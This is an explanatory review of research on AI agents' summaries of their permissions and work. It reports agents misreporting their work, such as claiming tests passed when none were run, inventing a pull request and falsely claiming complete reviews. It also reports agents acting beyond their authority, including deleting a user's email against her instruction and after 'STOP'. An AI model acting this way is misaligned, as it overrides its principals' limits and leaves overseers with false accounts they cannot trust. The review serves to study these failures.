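# AI-written summaries of delegated decisions: what they leave out and who should write and check them

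## What is a digest of delegated decisions, and why does an AI usually write it?

A digest of delegated decisions is a short periodic summary of what an AI system may decide on someone's behalf and what it has already decided. AI agents create the need for one. They are programs built around a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that can also use tools to send email, spend money or delete files. An agent that asked for approval at every step would save its owner little time, so people give agents standing permissions. These stay in force long after the occasion that prompted them, and someone who has given twenty over a year may have only a vague idea of what they allow in total.

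The principal is the person or organisation that hands decisions to an AI and remains answerable for them. The acting AI is the system authorised to make those decisions. A grant is a standing permission for the acting AI to decide one kind of matter without asking, and a limit is a condition on a grant, such as a spending cap or "only after I confirm". *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for software that controls what agents may do, similarly distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for a person without constraints, from conditional delegation, in which it may act only while certain conditions hold. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network.

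The record is the full list of grants and limits, together with the log of actions. Software keeps the record, and the acting AI does not write it. The grants and limits can be quite detailed. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol for producing evidence that an agent's transactions follow the rules. Each grant in the protocol has about a dozen fields, including who gave it, its purpose, the permitted counterparties, the maximum value, how long it lasts and the conditions that end it. The grant is append-only, meaning that nobody rewrites it later, and software checks at the time of each transaction whether it still holds.

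A digest is a view of the record, written for the principal. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, illustrates the difference between the two. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase, but for other tasks they can let Muse act without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, along with every permission the user has approved. Users can also ask Muse what it can access. Muse writes the answer itself, and that answer may not match the record. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows for the same gap by treating the principal's mandate as a revocable record and what the principal sees of the agent's behaviour as a separate, governed view.

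An invented example makes the terms concrete. A shop owner has given an AI 20 grants. Fifteen are routine, such as answering questions about opening hours or reordering wrapping paper. The other five are consequential items, which means that the owner would want to know about them because they could change what she allows:

- paying refunds up to $200
- accepting supplier price rises up to 5%
- renewing contracts for up to 12 months
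- sharing customer addresses with couriers
- deleting old email, but only after the owner confirms

Another owner might choose a different five. An item is consequential because of the principal's own interest in it, which can't be determined from the record alone.

### Authority and activity

A digest can report the acting AI's authority, which is what it may decide, and its activity, which is what it has decided. A report of activity alone omits any authority the AI hasn't used. Suppose a shop's AI may renew contracts for a year at a time, but none came up for renewal in March. An accurate account of March's activity wouldn't mention renewals, yet the AI could still commit the shop for a year on April 1. An owner who reads only about activity would learn of this authority after the AI had renewed a contract.

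A list of permissions has the opposite gap, because it doesn't show how the AI used them. The $200 cap on refunds looks the same whether the AI paid three refunds last month or three hundred, and whether or not the owner would have agreed with them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users want an action to be allowed and to match what they intended, and want to be able to work out afterwards what happened. A $190 refund on a flimsy complaint is within the cap, but the owner might have refused it, and she can only find that out from the AI's activity.

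Authority can also be hard to keep track of, even though the principal gave it, because people can hand it over without ever writing it down as a rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research systems and open-source proposals that let permissions vary from user to user. Five predict the permissions from context, such as the user's request, instead of asking the user. Two, including one of those five, turn a user's decisions to allow or deny particular actions into future policy, and the user has no way to prevent or undo the change. Only six of the 21 clearly let users alter or revoke a permission after setting it.

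The same survey looked at five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they mostly let users change permissions. But once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had access to a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app, and old sessions kept their permissions when the user reopened them. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval" it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one test it created an email draft and later said that the user's prompt had implied permission. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date. A digest that copied the setting "Needs approval" word for word would still have misled the user about what Claude could do unasked, because the setting itself did not match what Claude did.

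### Why an AI writes it

Digests usually exist because nobody will read the full record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, programs that write and run software on request. The logs held 355,942 tool calls (file reads, edits, commands and similar actions), or about 61 per session, while the agents' closing reports averaged fewer than four claims each. Reading one session's log would be tedious, and reading a month of logs from an agent that also handles email and orders would be a substantial task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also review earlier user studies, which found that people struggle to check an agent's work against its raw log and that developers rely on summaries and spot checks instead.

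Length is a weaker reason for having an AI summarize grants of authority, because an ordinary program could print the shop's 20 grants on one page. The case for an AI writer is stronger when a firm runs many agents, or when people write permissions as free text, which an ordinary program can't easily sort into columns. Six of the proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed use free-text permissions.

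The other reason is convenience. The acting AI already has the details of the work in its working memory, it produces fluent prose, and it normally ends a task with a message about what it did. Turning that message into a weekly summary takes one more instruction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that this arrangement is unusual. Research on trust in automation has generally assumed that a designer decides what a machine's operator sees, through a display or an event log, whereas an agent both does the work and generates the account of it. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), developers, and other agents that pick up the work later, rely mainly on the agent's report to decide how to proceed.

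Some companies now sell scheduled digests as a feature. MemClaw's *Agent Digests* summarize what each agent worked on, how much it did and how it went, so that operators need not read transcripts. They are off by default. Once a customer turns them on, the platform has a language model write one summary per agent on a schedule, covering the previous day or the previous Monday-to-Monday week. The agent does not initiate the summary. Administrators read the digests on a dashboard, which cover the agents' activity but not their standing permissions.

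Other products have some features of such a digest. Wix, a website builder, offers shops and restaurants an agent that can send discount coupons on its own, or with the owner's approval if the owner prefers, and email the team a summary report every Friday. Wix's example reports cover reservations, sales and customer feedback, so they are more about the business than the agent's own decisions. In Agent 365, a system for managing workplace agents, Microsoft shows an AI-generated summary of each session beside the event that triggered it, the actions taken and the final status. This at least puts the summary next to part of the log, though the summaries are produced for each session rather than on a schedule.

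The nearest product on the authority side, Microsoft's Access Review Agent, covered human access. It helped managers decide which colleagues should keep their access to groups and applications. A fixed scoring rule recommended approving or denying access based on signals such as whether the person had signed in, and a language model then turned those signals into a short justification. The agent could handle reviews of up to 35 decisions. Citing customer feedback, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the preview on 27 March 2026 and would not release the product generally.

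### Four ways a digest can fail

Suppose the shop owner now receives a digest of her 20 grants. It has 12 statements, one for each grant it mentions. Ten of them concern routine matters. This is how the five consequential grants fare:

| Grant in the record | In the digest |
|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | Present |
| Supplier price rises up to 5% | Missing |
| Contract renewals up to 12 months | Missing |
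| Sharing customer addresses with couriers | Missing |
| Deleting old email, only after the owner confirms | Present, without "only after the owner confirms" |

The digest's coverage, the share of items it mentions, is 12 out of 20 for all grants but only two out of five for the ones the owner cares about. Each item in the record that the digest doesn't mention is an omission. The missing condition on email deletion is also an omission, because a limit counts as an item. Omitting a grant leaves the owner unaware of a power, whereas omitting this limit makes the power to delete email look wider than the one she gave. If she remembers setting the condition, she may wonder whether it still applies, and if she has forgotten it, the digest will not remind her.

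A false statement is a sentence that the record contradicts. The shop's digest would contain one if it gave the refund cap as $100. An overclaim is a false statement that the AI did work which the record shows it did not do, such as "I checked every refund against the order history" when the log contains no such checks.

Salience is how important the writer judges an item to be, and it determines whether the item is included and how early it appears. A digest with misplaced salience gives items the wrong order or amount of space. For example, it could include all 20 grants with their limits, but start with opening hours and wrapping paper and list the sharing of customer addresses nineteenth. An owner who reads only the first five lines on her phone would miss the address sharing, just as if the digest had left it out.

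Framing covers wording or emphasis that changes the impression left by correct facts. For example, the refund grant could fairly be described as "Handles small refunds so that customers aren't kept waiting" or as "can pay out up to $200 of your money per refund without asking you". The owner might well leave the grant alone after reading the first description and tighten it after reading the second.

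Checking each sentence of the digest against the matching entry in the record can reveal only the false statement. The checker would catch the wrong refund cap but not the missing contract renewals, because no sentence mentions them. A badly ordered or soothingly worded digest also passes if each sentence matches the record. The email sentence is a borderline case. It passes if the checker asks only whether permission to delete email exists, and fails if the checker also compares the conditions.

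The same asymmetry affects research. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. This is a sensible way to collect false statements, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions because it requires a claim for the user to challenge.

### What kinds of evidence exist

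No published study appears to have given principals a periodic digest of standing authority and tested its contents or what they learned from it. The evidence comes from related kinds of text, and it applies to digests better in some respects than in others.

Self-reports, which an acting AI writes about its own work, are the closest match for the activity half of a digest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with logs and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can learn about the state of a task from the agent's report with what they can learn from the execution record. Both studies cover reports on coding work that is in progress or just finished, written for a reader who asked for it. A shop owner reading a digest of last month's decisions has less context, and neither study examines unused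 permissions.

The most relevant research for the authority half is on compaction, in which a summary replaces an agent's long working history so that it can continue within its memory limit. That history includes instructions and limits, so researchers can check whether they survive. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) includes a test very close to the shop's email grant, in which an agent reviews an inbox under the instruction not to act until the user says so, then continues from a summary of its own earlier work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracks what happens to users' constraints in real sessions. The main difference is that an AI reads a compaction summary, while the principal reads a digest. An AI may break a limit that its summary omits, whereas software may go on enforcing a limit that a digest omits, and the harm is to the principal's understanding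 of what she has allowed.

Research on summarisation usually has a model condense a document that somebody else wrote. Its findings are relevant to how an AI selects, orders and words the contents of a digest. They cannot show whether an AI treats its own decisions differently, because the model in those experiments is not reporting on anything it did.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people hand over authority to an AI assistant. Participants supervised the assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. Some allowed or denied each action, some let the assistant ask when unsure, and some first set standing rules for it to follow. The actions and their descriptions were the same for everyone, and the groups differed only in which actions ran automatically, prompted a question or were blocked.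 The test took place in a single sitting of about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget what they had allowed.

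## Do AI-written summaries keep the limits on what was authorised?

A language model can take in only a fixed amount of text at a time. This context window has to hold everything the agent is working from, including the user's messages, its own replies and every email or file it has opened. On a long job the window fills up, and compaction then usually works like this:

1. The software running the agent counts the text in the window after each step. When the total reaches a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the window, compaction starts.
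2. The software sends the history to a language model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the history.
4. The agent carries on. It can reopen files, but all it has left of the earlier conversation is whatever the summary contains.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summarising shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. Summaries of histories a tenth as long were about the same size, so the summary of a longer history has less room for each detail.

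Researchers can test whether compaction preserves a limit by putting one into a conversation, checking whether it appears in the summary, and watching what the agent does next.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, had started deleting her email without permission (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it a minute later not to do that, and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept issuing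 commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". It is easy to make because a trial on a small inbox can't reveal a failure that begins only when the context window fills up. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent afterwards produced an apology and wrote her rule into a memory file whose contents survive compaction.

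Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand. She thought she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the account to Yue. Her screenshot doesn't show whether the summary omitted the limit or the agent ignored one it still had.

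*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation so that its researchers could read the summaries. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a mailbox of 460 emails. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Compaction began once the history passed 100,000 tokens and used OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or one of four similar phrases, none of which gave permission to delete anything. The researchers ran the task up to compaction 20 times and continued each run once with each of the five phrases, making 100 sessions.

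The agent deleted no email before compaction. Afterwards it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. The limit was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the limit was present. The difference is large but rests on only 20 separate summaries. In the other 47 sessions where the limit was missing, the agent deleted nothing, so anyone who watched only for unauthorised deletions would have missed most of the omissions.

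Restating the limit in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restating a limit helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

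### How many limits survive

The same study tested 15 instructions in long histories of three types: everyday chat, work with tools, and online research. Some instructions were limits, such as not sending email on the user's behalf, and others were preferences, such as giving measurements in metric units. Each normally appeared once, in the user's first message. A second model judged whether the shortened history still contained the instruction, and its judgements matched a human's on all 50 examples the human checked.

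Across eight methods, an average of 17% of the instructions survived. Two of the methods cut or thin out the text without writing a summary, and they kept almost nothing. For the other six, in which a language model wrote the summary, the published rates average about 23%.

Neither average is a good predictor of a particular case. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions when it used OpenClaw's prompt, but only 7% in chats. The researchers assembled each chat from many separate conversations, so it contained hundreds of user messages, whereas a research session contained one or two. If someone has sent an assistant hundreds of short requests on different subjects, their history is more like the chats.

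Summaries kept far fewer of the limits when the tool-use history was longer. At 10,000 tokens, they kept up to about 90%. At 100,000 tokens, the best downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, kept 36%.

Survival also depended on where the instructions appeared. The 36% figure was for instructions in the first message. When the researchers put them in the middle of the history, 57% survived, and at the end, 80%. They suggest that late instructions survive more often because the request for a summary comes straight after them. This is a problem for standing permissions, because a limit set a year ago is at the start of the history, where instructions are least likely to survive, and the principal may well have forgotten it.

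Wording made less difference. With the same model and prompt, a plainly worded instruction survived 24% of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised that to 38%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and adding both raised it to 37%. In a separate test, most of the gain from repeating an instruction came from the first ten repetitions, and there was little more after thirty.

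The researchers also looked at 126 constraints that people had written into real requests for software changes. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, even though agents sometimes restated the constraints while working, which gave the summariser another chance to include them.

### Why a summary can serve the task and lose the limits

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* used stronger models and measured how well they completed long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, even though GPT-5.4 had about 15 compactions per run at the lower threshold instead of two. But on one set of tasks, replicating research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Someone who looked only at the other two models' scores would conclude that compaction does little harm.

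The rules fared much worse. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original. The task prompt stated these three rules once. The summarisation prompt asked the model to include constraints that should persist, yet on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a rule could not be recovered once it had been dropped. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73.

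The researchers then took 44 real coding sessions and identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| What the user had specified | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should not do or touch | 36.8% |

The overall loss was 24.5% with a judge from a different model family, compared with 19% with the first judge. The same gap appeared between the "what to build" category and the other two.

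The 81% here and the 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction* measure different things. Many constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, so a summary of the work almost has to mention them. *Lost in Context Compaction* mostly inserted instructions unrelated to the surrounding conversation, and tested mostly smaller models. For limits on a capable agent, a loss of a bit over a third is probably the better estimate, although it comes from a small sample of coding sessions.

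*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* offers a hypothesis about why summaries drop limits first. A model writing a summary selects what it will need to continue. It needs the goal and the next step to continue at all, but it needs the limits only to continue correctly. This would explain why prompting the model to include constraints wasn't enough, though the study did not test the hypothesis directly.

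The paper also explains why the loss doesn't change the score. If a summary omits a feature, the agent can often work it out again from the files it has written. But it can't work out from those files that it was told not to touch the payment code, because obeying that instruction left the code unchanged.

In the inbox experiment, for example, the user asked for suggestions, but one summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. This omission turned a request for advice into permission to act. The summary gave the agent a clear goal and no sign that a condition was missing.

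It is less clear how often the loss leads to a violation. Between one compaction and the next, agents in the program-rebuilding runs broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had omitted and 0.3% of the rules it had kept. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 retained ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. About half of the omitted constraints never became relevant again, whereas in the inbox experiment the limit applied to the next thing the agent might do.

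### Keeping limits out of the summariser's hands

A more explicit request helps somewhat. *Lost in Context Compaction* added a sentence to one prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In chats, the survival rate for constraints rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

Separating the two jobs worked much better. In the study's proposed fix, a small model checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. It writes each one as a single sentence and adds it to a list. Software attaches the whole list to the summary at each compaction, and the summariser cannot shorten it. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived, depending on the type of history.

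The agent's choices also improved. The researchers gave it questions with two possible answers, one of which complied with the instruction. It chose that answer about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary, little better than guessing, and 93 to 96% of the time with the list attached. With the full, uncompacted history it did so only 59 to 71% of the time, so some of the benefit came from putting the instructions where the model would use them.

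The extractor did worst on instructions about what the agent may do, keeping 88% of them. These instructions are the closest to limits on authority, and losing about one in eight would still be serious. The extractor is also prompted to discard uncertain cases, which keeps the list short but may leave out limits that someone only implied.

The list is a rough record that the extractor has to rebuild from conversation because nobody kept one. Where software already stores the grants and limits, it can copy them word for word into a digest, whoever writes the rest.

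### When an AI's suggestion becomes the user's decision

A summary can also report authority that nobody gave. Many agents keep a persistent memory, which is a set of short notes carried from one task to the next. A language model writes these notes by condensing earlier conversations, and it may keep a claim but drop its source. Suppose the shop's AI suggests renewing the courier contract and the owner never replies. If the note reads "The owner decided to renew the courier contract", the AI may later act on it.

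Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim. The user stated it in one, while in the other it came only from a source such as the assistant, a tool or an outside report, and the user never adopted it. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, mostly adapted from existing products, with seven language models. They then checked whether the notes gave the unadopted claim more authority than its source allowed.

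This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining one avoided the error only because it left out every unadopted claim. On average, the notes omitted 74% of these claims, kept 8% with the source intact, and gave 18% too much authority, so most of the claims that survived looked more authoritative than they were. The share given too much authority ranged from 5% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages cover seven kinds of error, including third-party reports that became facts about the user, so they don't show how often suggestions turned into decisions.

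The models often omitted the claim, which hid part of the problem. When the researchers required the models to keep it, the share of summaries that gave it too much authority rose to 56%. That share fell to 10% when they also told the models to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it.

In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a ready-made note and a task that depended on it. The agent should have acted if the claim in the note came from the user, and refrained otherwise.

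| What the agent's memory contained | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a label giving its level of authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both the description and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

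With the claim alone, the two rates are almost equal, so the agents weren't distinguishing what the user had authorised from what she hadn't. The general warning made them act less often in both cases but no better at telling the two apart. Describing the source in words helped a little, and the label helped far more without reducing the authorised work they did.

The tests were built so that these labels were always correct. In a final test, a model assigned the labels itself as part of the full process from conversation to note to action. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. This is encouraging, but the test used one chosen pair of models and a simple policy that set each label by the speaker's role. Real approvals can be harder to classify, as when an owner answers a proposal with "sounds good, let me think about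 it".

### What carries over to a digest

If models leave out limits because they don't need them to continue a task, then asking directly what the agent may do, and under what conditions, should remove much of the reason for the loss. A digest for a principal would require that question. The more explicit prompt in *Lost in Context Compaction* is only partial evidence, since it still asked mainly for a summary that would let the work continue. No prompt in these studies asked only for an account of the agent's authority.

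The writer's source material probably matters even more. The shop's 20 grants fit on one page, so a model summarising that page would have little to search or cut, and the 17% survival rate would be far too pessimistic. That rate becomes more relevant if the owner gives permissions in passing, nobody records them, and the acting AI writes the digest from its own working history. After several compactions, that history may no longer contain the limit on deleting email. The digest could then match everything still in the AI's context window and be wrong about what the owner authorised.

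Losses build up over successive digests only if each one updates the previous month's text. If the writer returns to the record each time, a limit missing from March's digest can reappear in April's.

Loss of source seems likely to carry over to digests more directly, because a digest has to state who gave each grant. A principal who reads "you decided to renew the courier contract" might notice that it is false, or might assume that she had forgotten deciding it. The experiments on agents can't show which she would do. People may also make better use of a source described in words than the models in Zhan and colleagues' study did.

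A direct test would start with a record that the researchers know in full, containing limits of different ages, grants that the AI never uses, and proposals from the AI that nobody approved. After some simulated months of work, a model would write digests from the record, from the acting AI's working history, and from the previous digest, with the same length allowance each time. The researchers would check whether each limit was still attached to the right grant with its amounts and conditions unchanged, and whether any unapproved proposal had become a decision. Principals would also need to mark the important items before seeing any digest, because losing the limit on deleting email matters more to the shop owner than losing one on reordering wrapping paper.

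## How much of what an AI did does its own report tell?

The activity half of a digest would most likely draw on reports that the acting AI already writes. These reports are easier to check than most AI writing, because the software running the agent logs each file it opens and each command it runs. Researchers can compare a report with the log to see what it leaves out.

### One action in eleven

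Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this comparison for 5,851 coding sessions. For each session, they collected the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its report, which they took to be the session's last message. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work on their own projects, and 83% of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A language model first split each report into separate claims. About 63% of the claims described an action, such as editing a file. Another 32% described an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% described something the agent had left alone. Software then matched claims to log entries using the file names and commands they mentioned, and a language model decided the cases that these rules couldn't settle. Each claim could match one action at most. Omission is the share of actions left over:

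omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate omission, the share of a session's actions that its report leaves out, for 5,115 sessions. The median was 0.949 and the mean was 0.906, so on average a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. If three of those claims match three different actions, omission is 1 − 3/59, or 0.949.

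They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log from 0 to 1 using F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions. The mean score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

### Why a short report can still be a good one

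A report has to be shorter than the log, because nobody would read one that mentioned all 59 actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, but argue that what matters is how much shorter the reports are and what they leave out.

The omission figure and the recoverability score mainly reflect how few claims the agents made, though. A report with four claims, each matched to at most one action, must omit at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.932, of a session of 59 actions. The actual median was 0.949. Recoverability is limited in a similar way. A perfectly accurate list of four of the 59 actions would score 0.127, and the median report scored 0.143.

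The method also makes omission look higher than it is, in two ways. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve price pages" can match only one action, although a reader learns about twelve. And only the last message counts as the report, while the log covers the whole session, so a developer who made five requests may have read about the first four in earlier replies. The AI judge that matched the harder claims biased the results in the other direction, because it favored the agents too much, and it failed its check against human coding.

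More importantly, omission counts every action equally, so opening a file to look up a name counts as much as deleting a folder. Of the 355,942 actions in the sessions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting folders or overwriting shared work. If agents had reported only those commands, overall omission would have been 0.997, but developers would have been far better off than if agents had reported everything else, which would have brought omission down to 0.003. The published figures don't include how many of the 1,148 the agents mentioned.

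The same thing could happen to the shop owner. Suppose her AI takes 400 actions in March, mostly reading email and looking up orders, and makes five decisions that she would want to know about. A digest with one line on each of those decisions would have an omission of 0.9875, and so would a digest with five lines about opening hours that covers none of them. Someone has to mark the consequential items in the log before anyone can count how many a report leaves out, and nobody had marked them in these sessions.

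When an agent mentions three or four actions out of 59, the reader's picture of the work depends on which ones it chose. A month of work would contain many more actions, so the choice would matter even more.

The reader also can't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because reports were about equally thin whether or not the work went well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and the recoverability score was the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

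### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble what the agent planned or what it did. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types and compared their order.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it reads the file, edits it twice and stops. Its report implies that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three of the report's steps appear in order in the plan, but only two appear in the log. The score is the difference between the two shares, 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. It is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when the report is closer to the log.

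In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median score was exactly zero and 39% of the scores were positive, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as the work departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. Allowing for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this.

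The measure is coarse because it records that the agent edited something but not which file, and because a report with four claims can produce only a few different scores. The score and the measure of departure also use the same log, so misclassified actions could account for part of the correlation. Even so, the result is worrying, because a reader depends most on the report when the agent has departed from its announced plan. Agents did this routinely, dropping an average of 28% of their planned steps.

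The shop's AI might plan to check each refund against the order history, then stop checking when the order system becomes slow. A report that drifted toward the plan would include the checks it skipped. The owner's rules could influence a digest in the same way, leading the AI to describe the refunds as she had asked it to handle them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test this, but developers' complaints provide some evidence for it.

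### Misreports that developers caught

In two cases that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent reported work that did not appear in its log. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass." The log showed 12 actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through the test files, so the agent had never run a test. In another session the agent reported "Created PR #117" (a pull request, or proposal to merge changes into a shared project). The log showed 11 commands inspecting the results of an automated check, followed by some file reading, but no command that created a pull request.

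*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used developers' objections to find problems like these in 20,574 coding sessions. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the data overlap with Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically it claimed that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

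The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of all reports or sessions. False claims could be much more common than complaints about them, because a developer who believed a false claim had no reason to object, and one who fixed the problem without mentioning it left no record in the conversation.

In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues describe agents reporting that a condition set by the developer had been met, despite visible evidence that it hadn't. This is the closest evidence on whether agents' reports overstate how well they followed the user's rules. The shop's equivalent would be a digest saying that the AI deleted old email "after your confirmation" when the owner had confirmed nothing. She would find this harder to spot than a missing limit, because the sentence matches the rule she remembers setting.

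Misreporting made up 26.66% of complaints when developers used agents from a command line, compared with 20.36% when they used them inside a code editor. Developers tend to hand over larger jobs on the command line and work more closely with the agent in an editor. Misreports may plausibly be more common when people supervise less, but the two settings also involve different agents and tasks, so the comparison can't establish that.

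Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of complaints per user message fell, while the share of complaints involving misreporting rose. The rise was not statistically significant within either setting, so part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions. Misreporting has at least not declined as quickly as some other problems, such as faulty code.

Agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. Tang and colleagues found 1,504 episodes of all kinds that were visibly resolved within the conversation. The agent fixed the problem on its own in 3% of them and after an objection in 91%. A shop owner who reads a digest three weeks later is less likely to object, because she did not watch the work and may not know what the correct account would be.

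### How often agents claim to have read everything

A controlled test can show how often agents misreport, if the researchers know what the agent should have done and record whether it did it. Complaints don't give this rate, because nobody knows how many false claims went unnoticed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran one such test, OverclaimBench, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

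The researchers gave agents five sets of files to review and asked for a one-page brief on each. Three sets contained code: a billing service with 100 files, a cloud infrastructure configuration with 100, and a payments service with 221. The other two were a collection of 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents, from which the agent had to work out what the team should do next. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set.

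The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to hide anything. Each set of files fitted in the context window of every commercial model tested, so those models could not have skipped files for lack of room. Software then checked which files each agent had opened. The standard was generous, since a file counted if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it.

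The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of these runs, the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review. A language model compared the report from each incomplete review with the list of unopened files and judged 80.4% of these reports misleading. In 52.8% of all the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The other 19.6% of reports disclosed that the review was incomplete.

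All 12 models were misleading in more than half of their incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. They misled in different ways, as these six show:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of completeness | Gap not mentioned | Gap disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
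| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of any model tested, so someone who checked only for false statements would rank it first. But about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed a gap in its review or denied it.

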